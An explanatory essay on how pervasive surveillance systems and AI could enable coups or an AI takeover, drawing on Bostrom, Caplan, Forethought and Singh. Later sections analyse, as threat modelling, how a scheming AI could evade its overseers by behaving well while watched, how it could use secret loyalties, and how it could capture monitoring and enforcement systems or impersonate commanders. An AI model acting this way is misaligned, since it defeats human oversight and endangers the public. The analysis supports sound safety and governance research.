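# Pervasive Monitoring Infrastructure and AI-Enabled Seizures of Power

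## What monitoring systems can do, and the ways of taking power

Monitoring infrastructure is the linked set of sensors, interception systems, identity registers and databases that an operator can use to observe a population. Police forces, immigration agencies, armies and private companies each run parts of it, mostly for everyday purposes such as finding stolen cars, checking benefit claims or calling up conscripts. Recently, several of these operators have linked previously separate databases and used AI systems for some of the reading and searching that teams of analysts once did.

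The political worry is that a system able to find and follow anyone would also help a small group trying to take over a state, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The opposite view, also a serious one, is that close monitoring can expose plotters before they act, and may do so often enough to prevent more seizures of power than it enables. Judging between these views requires knowing what the systems do now and what people who seize power need from others.

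### The layers of a monitoring system

Collection is the gathering of raw observations. The most disputed collector in the United States is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose roadside cameras record the number plate, make and colour of every passing car, so police can look up where a driver has been. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to company figures reported in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). The company says it has over 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). In 2024, a California police department found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent (Anderson, 2026). China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras of all kinds, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It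 Will Chill Social Progress*.

Identification attaches a name to the observation. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, can point a phone at someone in the street and see biographical details and any removal order. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, described an internal plan to give potentially more than a thousand local police agencies a second app of this kind, backed by a database of hundreds of millions of images.

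London's police use a narrower design, in which cameras scan everyone who walks past but look only for faces on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the method with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, roughly ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. A watchlist limits what the operator can learn about strangers, but police compile the list and could change it. In May 2026 the force used the cameras at a protest, the first such use according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

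Many identification systems rely on an identity register. The largest biometric register is India's Aadhaar. According to government figures at Digital India, it has about 1.34 billion living holders and has completed more than 170 billion authentications.

Storage and linking turn separate sightings and files into one record per person. The American example is SAVE, a forty-year-old federal system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states submit whole voter rolls at once. By September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible non-citizens, according to a government court filing quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some of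 those flagged were citizens eligible to vote.

AI has most changed analysis, the searching, sorting and summarising that makes a large store of data usable. Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE is building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and has 12 AI applications in service. According to FedScoop, one tool in the DHS inventory, supplied by the software company Palantir, uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants for deportation officers. The same methods work on data that governments buy from commercial brokers, and Just Security argues that language models make such data a greater risk to privacy.

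Anthropic, which develops Claude, has found governments using it for surveillance. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that a single employee or contractor can now automate work that once took a team of analysts. Klein thinks this makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not much change whom governments target. The cases did not involve Anthropic's most powerful models.

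An enforcement function is any part of the system that acts on people, for example by blocking a phone, a payment, a journey or an account. Russia's electronic draft register shows how the earlier layers feed one. According to *Electronic military register*, a briefing by the European Union Agency for Asylum, the register gathers address, employment, health, tax, police and property records, and border officers check it when a man tries to leave the country. The enlistment office automatically receives data on people entering the country. Russian law forbids a man to leave the country from the day officials lodge his summons, and if he fails to report within 20 days of the date on it, he faces bans on driving, borrowing and registering property.

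Enforcement has lagged behind the law. In EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a Russian lawyer said in October 2025 that only the travel ban was working, and a researcher described men with pending summonses who got through border control because it could not see the summonses. Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) reports that a man under restrictions could still take out loans at the end of that year. According to a later report by Kohanets, *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons*, automatic exit bans have since begun to reach conscripts. Anyone assessing such a system should therefore check which restrictions work today, since a law can list powers that the software does not yet enforce.

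### Why centralising the layers matters

Separate monitoring systems protect people, if clumsily, because anyone who wants to use all of them has to persuade many custodians. Centralising the systems leaves fewer custodians to persuade. According to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026), thousands of agencies in 49 states can search Flock's data across jurisdictions, so someone with credentials from one town can search data collected far beyond it. In August 2026 the police department of Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees whom it accused of looking up friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras.

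A single chain of command has a similar effect on whole databases. The expanded SAVE began with a presidential order of 25 March 2025. The two agencies signed a data-sharing agreement on 15 May and launched the system a week later, 58 days after the order, without first publishing the notice that the Privacy Act requires. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives this chronology in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and also recounts the Act's origins. In the 1960s officials proposed a computerised federal data centre that would merge the files of many agencies, probably under Social Security numbers. The public objected, and Congress passed the Act in 1974 to prevent "formal or de facto national data banks".

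The court found that the new SAVE broke that law and set the system aside in June 2026. In September the Supreme Court allowed its use again for now, with three justices dissenting. The law was written to prevent this kind of linking, and so far it has interrupted it for about three months.

When many customers depend on one supplier, the supplier can change the rules for all of them at once. Flock announced in August 2026 that it would cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven and require all police customers to adopt a tool that flags abnormal searches. Both changes strengthen safeguards, but a supplier in the same position could also weaken them.

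Centralisation has some safety benefits. Savannah learned of the misuse through Flock's own audit function, and a court order against one national system takes effect everywhere, unlike an order against one town's cameras. Flock's network also remains partly decentralised because cities can leave it. At least 100 have switched off cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to a campaign group's count reported in Anderson. Citizens and towns cannot leave a national register in the same way.

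### Ways of taking power

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the head of government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 since 1950, including failed attempts. Niger's 2023 coup succeeded, while Turkey's in 2016 failed. The plotters do not hold the top office, so they need some troops to follow them and the rest of the armed forces to stand aside.

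In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office extends their power illegally, such as by dissolving the constitution or refusing to accept an electoral defeat. Tunisia's president succeeded in 2021, while Peru's president failed in 2022. Such a leader starts with lawful command of the police, the ministries and their databases, but needs officials, judges and officers to keep obeying once the orders are no longer lawful.

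An AI-enabled coup is a coup or self-coup in which AI does work that used to need many human collaborators. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely people to attempt one. The paper notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person took over those jobs, such refusals would no longer matter. This scenario involves AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, well beyond what existed when the paper was written in April 2025. Replacing analysts in a surveillance agency requires much less capable AI, and Klein's account suggests that this has begun.

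In an AI takeover, an AI system gains lasting control over a state or the world against the will of its people. The AI needs no willing human partner, though it may depend on people who do not know what they are helping. AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups can overlap. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and rule until those systems take power for themselves.

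### How control of a monitoring system changes hands

Capture means that control of a monitoring system passes to someone who may not lawfully use it that way. There are five routes:

- By order: someone with formal authority over the system tells its staff to use it unlawfully.
- By force: armed people occupy the place from which staff run the system and compel them to cooperate, or replace them.
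- Through an insider: a person with valid access uses it for private or political ends, or lends it to others.
- By intrusion: an outsider gains access by defeating the system's security.
- Through the supplier: the company that builds, hosts or maintains the system uses its own access, or passes access on.

The system's attack surface is all the points at which someone could gain unauthorised use of it. Different actors would use different routes. A president attempting a self-coup would begin by giving orders. A colonel would need force or an ally inside, while the head of a technology company might already have access as the system's supplier. A misaligned AI could break in or, as a kind of insider, misuse access that its operators had given it for analysis.

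Insider misuse is the easiest to document. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, catalogues more than 100 incidents involving number plate readers, including stalking and wrongful stops. Axios reports that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the cameras over 40 times to track a former partner. These abuses are personal rather than political, and they mainly show that someone with a valid login and a bad motive can use the system to follow another person.

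The campaign site Ban the Cams reports in *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* (2025) that US Customs and Border Protection gained access to the cameras in 2025 through a pilot programme run by Flock, their supplier, and that some police departments did not know they were sharing data with the agency. Capture of a monitoring system by official order is harder to recognise while it is happening, because the order comes from the proper office and its lawfulness may be in dispute. Judges have disagreed for that reason about SAVE, the federal system for checking immigration status and citizenship.

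### Four questions

The claim that monitoring infrastructure makes a seizure of power easier bundles together several claims, and they can fail separately.

Formal models and historical cases are two ways to study whether a monitoring system would help someone seize power. The models treat a coup as a problem of coordination among people who must guess what the others will do. They can show the conditions under which better information or blocked communications would change the result, but not how often those conditions hold. Histories of coups and surveillance agencies show what plotters and rulers actually used, but most of the cases predate the systems described above.

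Records of security breaches and misuse can settle whether someone could capture a monitoring system, and tests and incidents involving AI systems bear on whether an AI could do so with little human help. But the records include only breaches that somebody discovered, and a thief who copies a database does not gain the power to stop people at the border. An AI's success in a test may also depend on conditions that a real operator would not allow.

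A small group clearly doesn't need pervasive monitoring infrastructure to attempt to seize power, since people attempted hundreds of coups before anyone could search a nation's faces or car journeys. The question is whether the infrastructure can replace helpers whom the group would otherwise have to win over. Comparing historical cases helps somewhat in answering this. There are no cases involving AI far more capable than today's, so researchers have to rely on philosophical arguments and scenarios. They can use these to identify what a conclusion assumes, for example that a very capable AI could not simply build its own means of watching people, but not to estimate how often an outcome would occur.

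If monitoring prevents more seizures of power than it enables, that would outweigh many unfavorable findings on the other three questions. Statistical studies that compare many countries over many years come closest to settling whether it does, but they face two difficulties. Rulers who fear a coup have reason to watch their officers more closely, so surveillance and coup attempts may rise together even where surveillance works. And plotters who give up for fear of discovery may leave no trace to count.

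Counting the seizures of power that surveillance prevents can also mislead. Surveillance of officers is a form of coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make coups harder, and it benefits a leader who has just carried out a self-coup as much as an elected one. Each coup it stops against the self-coup leader would count as a seizure prevented, even though that leader's own seizure stands. Coup-proofing also does not reliably protect the ruler. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that sidelining powerful officers and setting up rival forces can raise the odds of a challenge.

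## Arguments and scenarios about universal monitoring and takeover

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most ambitious case for monitoring everyone. Bostrom worried that a future invention might let almost anybody kill millions of people, and that only constant surveillance could then stop them. The paper is not about coups, but it bears on takeovers because he accepts that a despot could use the same surveillance system and still sees a reason to build it.

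### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky, since physics could have turned out otherwise.

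Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

Bostrom gives the default condition three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No authority can reliably solve coordination problems between states. And motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too.

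Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technology would require ending invention nearly everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy only delays the danger, because other scientists rediscover what the first ones hid. Deterrence does not work on people who don't mind getting caught. Changing people's motives might also help little. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people it would take to cause the destruction with a given technology. If one person is enough, reducing a group of a thousand to five hundred would barely lower the risk.

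That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance is needed because one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others. Huemer (2020), another philosopher, sees a similar danger. He argues that technology that is more powerful for good purposes is usually more powerful for bad ones too, so he expects continued progress to eventually let a single person destroy everything cheaply and easily.

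Bostrom sketches what full preventive policing could look like in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. AI systems and human supervisors also watch for abuse by the officers. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the tag films whatever the wearer types.

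Bostrom thinks the system would become affordable if its cost fell to around $140 per person per year. He calculates that it could then cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He expects that at this price it would save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He does not estimate what the system would cost today.

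Bostrom's argument makes constant surveillance central only where the danger comes from individuals or small groups, which is a narrower scope than the vignette suggests. Where powerful states have reasons to strike first, Bostrom thinks that monitoring their own citizens would do little to help and could even make war worse by strengthening governments' hold over their populations. One of his examples of a danger between powerful actors is a race to build superintelligent AI, in which the leading developer must either launch before its system is safe or fall behind a less careful rival. On his account, monitoring the public would therefore offer little protection against reckless AI developers backed by their government.

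*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe and whether technology must keep developing. The first objection does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which requires only a few such people and, for the worst inventions, only one. The second matters more, because societies can avoid particular lines of research without halting all of it. Bostrom recommends this for some technologies, though he thinks it would give only partial protection. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

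None of this directly concerns seizures of power, but a state that could intercept any small group preparing a gravely illegal act could also intercept most coup plotters, except those who run the system or capture it. Bostrom acknowledges that better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion, and he describes a world government as a single point of failure. In a footnote, he gives an example of a coup putting even the most closely guarded systems in the wrong hands. At one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

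### Caplan and Church on the danger of the cure

The economist Bryan Caplan had warned about such remedies eleven years earlier, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. By Caplan's count, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used most of it to try to remake human nature. If Caplan is right, a future regime that only wanted to stay in power could be much less violent than Stalin's and still very hard to remove.

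Caplan takes some comfort from how briefly the worst regimes lasted. In a 2005 Econlib post, written while he was working on the chapter, he wrote that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin's death, and that China let people resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. These regimes were vulnerable at succession because the next leader might not share the last one's zeal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks several changes could remove such weaknesses, including better surveillance, tools for engineering behaviour, longer-lived leaders and the disappearance of rival countries. In another Econlib post, he quotes the chapter's passage on a regime that genetically screens citizens for their political leanings.

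Surveillance is thus one of several supports in Caplan's account, and he worries more about world government. In the chapter, as he quotes it at Econlib (2008), he guesses that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He finds it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade countries to unite when "unification itself is the greater threat". In the same post, he says he has never lost a night's sleep over world totalitarianism.

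In 1975 Senator Frank Church chaired a Senate committee investigating abuses by American intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 17 August that year, he agreed that the United States needed to monitor its enemies' messages abroad, but warned that the government could turn this existing capability on Americans at any time. If a dictator ever took charge, he said, "there would be no way to fight back", because the government could find out about even the most careful efforts to organise resistance.

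Church had given a similar warning that summer, before the committee's first public hearings. In a recording replayed in Welna's (2015) NPR report, *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe*, he said the government had the potential to monitor any telephone conversation or telegram. According to In These Times' *Why Activists Today Should Still Care About the 40-Year-Old Church Committee Report*, the committee repeated the concern in its report and described how agencies had used vague terms such as "subversive activities" to justify watching people who posed no threat. A declassified NSA history names Church among the Americans on the agency's watch list.

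In Church's warning, the dictator has already taken charge. Church was describing how surveillance could make a tyrant impossible to remove, not whether it would help someone become one. The distinction matters a great deal for a colonel planning a coup, who does not yet control the NSA. It matters much less in a self-coup, where the leader already commands the agencies and the outcome depends on whether people manage to organise against him.

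### Where the two sides part

Bostrom concedes most of what Caplan and Church fear. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he explicitly declines to say where the balance lies. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presented the panopticon as a cure-all, and after readers objected, its author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" on the point.

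The main dispute is whether to build the system before anyone needs it. Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, so he considers building one in advance and keeping it on standby. Church warned about this same arrangement, in which only law and custom kept an enormous capability from being used domestically. Bostrom himself calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

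His defence is that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a rushed and more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Caplan, by contrast, argues from history that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated". That lesson comes from problems such as poverty, where a country that did nothing could still recover. It is less persuasive for a weapon that anyone could make and that might kill a billion people the first time someone used it.

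The reasoning behind the apocalyptic residual also applies to the people in charge. Bostrom expects that among billions of people a few will want to do terrible things. Far fewer people will control a surveillance system, but the system may last for generations, and each new set of rulers is another chance for someone to misuse it. If, for illustration, the chance of a would-be despot gaining control were 1% a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39%. The risk from new inventions accumulates in the same way, so comparing the two risks requires estimates of both yearly rates, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

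Bostrom's answer is to design the system so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only what a particular decision requires. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice. The answer is more convincing against a rogue official than against a ruler who can replace all of those parties.

His argument also supports a narrower power than the panopticon would create. It justifies only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as building a doomsday weapon. Cameras and microphones that can reveal someone assembling a bomb can also reveal someone organising a strike, so the limit would have to come from rules, which a person seizing power would want to change.

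Finally, the disasters on each side differ in how long they last. Bostrom counts the loss of 15% of the world's people as devastation, and humanity might recover from that. Caplan's world government would last at least a thousand years. Anyone who gives great weight to the distant future could therefore accept that the world is vulnerable and still reject the panopticon, unless the likely catastrophe was far worse than Bostrom's minimum.

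### Surveillance in the AI coup scenarios

AI changes this debate because it could do the monitoring and much of the other work of ruling. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors, none of which is monitoring infrastructure.

The first risk is AI openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and their designers might never specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The paper describes this as especially likely in a crisis, when an army wants new systems quickly and has little patience for safeguards.

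The second risk factor in "AI-Enabled Coups" is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that developed it. If a company's AI systems do most of its research, an executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on in turn. Systems that the army bought years later might still carry it. According to the paper, inserting such a loyalty unnoticed would have been very difficult with the AI of April 2025, when the paper was published.

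The last factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. A few executives or officials might have systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. In the extreme case, one person could direct millions of such systems. The factors reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access could use the AI to insert secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

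In arguments about AI-enabled takeover, surveillance appears mostly as something that AI makes cheaper. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch many more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents.

One scenario in the report is an executive coup, called a self-coup here. A head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and obtains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce. The AI's messaging and influence campaigns win his party landslide victories. He then uses AI to monitor the population and to bring court cases against selected opponents. He also has it carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he faces so little resistance that he dissolves the legislature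 and installs his own governing body.

In this story, the leader's exclusive access to AI makes the coup possible. He might well succeed without mass surveillance, since he has already won landslides by the time he starts watching the public. Surveillance would probably help him most with the court cases, because prosecutors who want to charge only opponents need detailed records of what those opponents have done. An existing system would also spare him the delay and controversy of building one.

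The report's scenarios are illustrations with no probabilities attached, but they show that restricting surveillance would leave several routes to an AI-enabled coup open. In one scenario, a company chief orders a robot workforce to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He would have to know where those officials were, but would not need to monitor the whole population.

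### When officials can no longer refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve human needs partly because they rely on human workers. As AI replaces those workers, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system is trying to take control.

The security forces are their clearest example of this dependence. Even a totalitarian state has needed people to staff its police, intelligence services and army, and those people limit what it can do. A government cannot harm them or the communities they come from too badly, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

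Automation weakens both limits. The paper predicts that governments will find this attractive, since AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A state that could use surveillance to predict unrest and shut it down early would also have less to fear from protest and revolution, which the paper describes as the population's last resort.

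This argument implies that the danger of a monitoring system depends less on how much it records than on how many people must cooperate before it can hurt someone. A vast camera network run entirely by human operators and police officers gives many people a chance to refuse, while a smaller system that automatically decides whom to detain, and sends machines to detain them, gives almost nobody that chance. London's facial recognition covers millions of faces but relies on officers to stop and arrest people, so it leaves more room for refusal than an automatic exit ban does.

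Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of a coup among the things that restrain autocrats, so preventing coups may not always be good. If a president replaces disloyal officers with obedient machines, the risk of a military coup may fall sharply while a self-coup becomes easier.

A weak point in the argument is its assumption that AI systems will obey orders that people would have refused. Whether they do depends on choices made by their developers and buyers. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. If that worked, some of the power to refuse would pass from officials to AI systems. But a leader who wanted obedient systems could try to have that training removed, and a single change could apply to every copy, whereas making a police force equally obedient would mean replacing thousands of people one by one.

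### What a captured system would offer a misaligned AI

The scenarios so far have involved a human taking power. Unlike a human plotter, a misaligned AI would have no body, no legal authority and, at first, no followers. A monitoring system could partly make up for this in four main ways.

Pervasive monitoring could help an AI that is trying to seize power find its opponents. Linked databases would reveal where a judge, an engineer or an opposition politician lives, who their associates are and how they travel. Church feared that a dictator would use surveillance this way. It would work best against people who were already prominent or organised. Identifying future opponents in a whole population is harder and would produce many mistakes. Bostrom raises the possibility of jailing anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting an atrocity. Among people just above that threshold, the authorities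 would jail about 99 harmless people for each dangerous one.

A more immediate use would be to watch the AI's overseers, the people able to shut it down or retrain it. If the AI could tell that they had become suspicious, it could behave well until they lost interest. A national camera network would be of limited help, because the most useful evidence is inside the company or agency that runs the AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related risk, in which companies unknowingly use scheming AI systems, meaning ones that covertly pursue misaligned goals, to automate their own research. The systems could then gather access and resources without anyone noticing. A scheming AI in that position might learn of its overseers' suspicions from the developer's email and safety tests.

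In Bostrom's panopticon, AI software reviews all the recordings first and passes on only what it flags as suspicious, so human officers depend on it to know where to look. If that software were misaligned, it could leave its allies out of the alerts or send officers after its critics, without having to break into any system. Bostrom includes checks on the officers, but some of those checks are also AI systems and could be misaligned in the same way.

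A captured system could also help an AI impersonate people in authority. Intercepted calls and messages show how a commander speaks, whom they trust and what they are working on, and control of an official channel would make a false order more convincing. Forethought similarly describes human plotters breaking into military communications to create the impression that a coup is bound to succeed. The real commander can contradict the deception, so it won't last long unless the plotters can also keep that commander from being heard.

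Enforcement functions would let the AI act on people directly, which information alone would not. If software already blocks payments and phones, the AI could use it without a physical body, and the officials who carry out a travel ban may have no reason to question it. Russia's draft register shows how one database entry can set off a series of restrictions, at least where the software works as the law intends. But using these functions on a large scale would alert banks, border officers and engineers to the capture, and many of them could stop obeying or switch equipment off. Enforcement functions would therefore be most useful to an AI for a short, decisive period, or against a few people whose complaints others might dismiss as a computer error.

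### Would a capable AI need existing systems?

Existing monitoring infrastructure may matter little if the AI is capable enough. To take over a state, it would have to overcome or outmanoeuvre an army, a government and probably other AI systems. An AI with the cyber skills and strategic ability to do that could surely also locate its opponents. It could break into phones and private cameras one at a time, buy data from commercial brokers or persuade people to give it information. In that case, a government that dismantled its central databases would deprive the AI only of a convenience, and would lose whatever protection those databases gave against ordinary plotters.

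The AI might also seize power in a way that hardly depends on monitoring people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's Forethought report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three depend on AI systems that the state's armed forces have already deployed. In the fourth, someone with exclusive access to very capable AI secretly designs and manufactures their own military force. The report is about human plotters, but a misaligned AI with the same abilities could in principle do the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could end up with most of the power even without planning a takeover.

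The same Forethought report also provides the best support for a reply. Another of its four routes is to hack military AI. According to the report, this could not have produced a coup at the time of writing, because armies did not yet have enough autonomous weapons. Once armies deploy them widely, an attacker could seize a fighting force without building one. Many of those weapons might also share the same software, and therefore the same flaws. By analogy, each monitoring system that a government builds and connects lowers the ability an AI needs to cause serious harm, because an AI too weak to create a national surveillance network might still be able to misuse one.

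Building from nothing is also more conspicuous. Forethought points out that creating a substantial military force has always been slow and visible, and expects only very advanced AI to change that. An AI secretly assembling its own surveillance network would likewise have to obtain computing power and break into many separate systems, and someone could notice each intrusion. If it already had authorised access to a central system, its searches could look like normal work.

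People are also in the habit of obeying existing systems, and intelligence alone cannot easily create that habit. An AI might build an excellent map of where everyone is, but border officers would not turn people away because of it. They act on the official register because the law requires it and because the register is usually right. To replace that obedience, an AI would need its own forces or would have to persuade a great many people. It would therefore be harder for an AI to do without existing enforcement functions than without existing cameras or databases.

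The objection and the reply can both be right, at different levels of AI ability. Suppose an AI needs a certain level of ability to take over without existing monitoring systems, and a somewhat lower level to take over with them. An AI below the lower level fails even with the systems, and one above the higher level succeeds even without them. Dismantling the systems or protecting them better therefore prevents a takeover only while the most capable misaligned AI is between the two levels.

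How long that period lasts depends on how AI develops. Forethought thinks that once AI can automate its own research, the abilities most useful for a coup could all appear at around the same time. A misaligned AI might then pass through the range in months, before governments had finished changing their systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower change, in which states hand over one function after another to AI. In that case the period could last years, and decisions about which databases to link and which restrictions to automate would have time to affect the outcome.

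## Formal models of why coups succeed

How much a captured monitoring system would help someone seize power depends on what decides a coup. If superior force decides it, plotters gain most from knowing where loyal troops are. If popularity decides it, surveillance helps them little, because watching people does not win them over. If soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, plotters gain most from controlling what soldiers hear about one another. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) compares these three explanations of coups and argues for the last one.

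### Battle, election or coordination game

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, the best-known account of a coup as a battle, is a handbook that stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. On this view, the more competent side usually wins. Singh objects, as Orbach explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), that both sides want to rule the same country, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. Both sides therefore hold back some of their force, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

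Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed, who had joined or resisted coups, told him that their politics had little to do with the side they chose. They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both gave them reason to join the likely winner. This counts against treating a coup as a violent election, in which each side wins support by persuading officers that its cause is right. Civilian opinion can also be a poor guide to whether a coup will happen. In June 2014 a forecaster on an American political science blog judged military intervention in Lesotho unlikely because very few citizens supported military rule. By the end of August the prime minister had fled to South Africa, saying the army had overthrown him, though he soon returned. Singh used the case at Good Authority to explain why such forecasts fail, and the forecaster later conceded the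 mistake there in a review of Singh's book.

Singh models a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing". According to Beth Rabinowitz's review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, he starts from the battle of the sexes, a standard example in which two people prefer different evenings out but each would rather go along with the other than go alone. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but nearly all of them would rather end up on the same side than shoot at one another. This would explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. Singh said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that the more violence plotters use, the weaker their position probably is.

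### Making a fact

Singh calls the plotters' central task "making a fact". *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, describes this as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Plotters have usually tried this on national radio or television. In Singh's account, a speech about the government's crimes achieves little, but a false claim that the important commanders have already joined may become true because officers act on it.

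The claim can work without convincing anybody. As the book review *Power Lies Trembling* points out, an officer who sees through it may still fall in line if he expects others to believe it, or to think that he will. Its effect therefore depends on common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A national broadcast creates common knowledge because each listener knows that the others are listening too. Singh told On the Media in 2016 that Twitter is good at spreading information but spreads it "privately", though he thought it was too early to judge social media.

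Governments can use the same mechanism. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

If Singh is right, surveillance is a poor substitute for a channel that everyone watches. A captured monitoring system could show plotters which commanders were wavering, and AI could write each of them a tailored message. But an officer persuaded in private still does not know what the others will do. An enforcement function that kept the government's reply from reaching the army could be more useful to the plotters.

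### An officer's choice in numbers

Suppose an officer hears that a coup has begun and must choose a side. The payoffs below are invented, but their order is realistic, and the worst outcome is joining a coup that fails.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | +1 | −4 |
| Officer stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 4. Staying loyal is worth −*p*. Joining is better when 5*p* − 4 exceeds −*p*, or when *p* is above 2/3.

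At *p* = 0.5, joining is worth −1.5 and loyalty −0.5, so the officer stays loyal. If a broadcast raises his estimate to 0.7 without changing his politics or the plotters' weapons, joining is worth −0.5 and loyalty −0.7, so he joins even though he still expects a loss.

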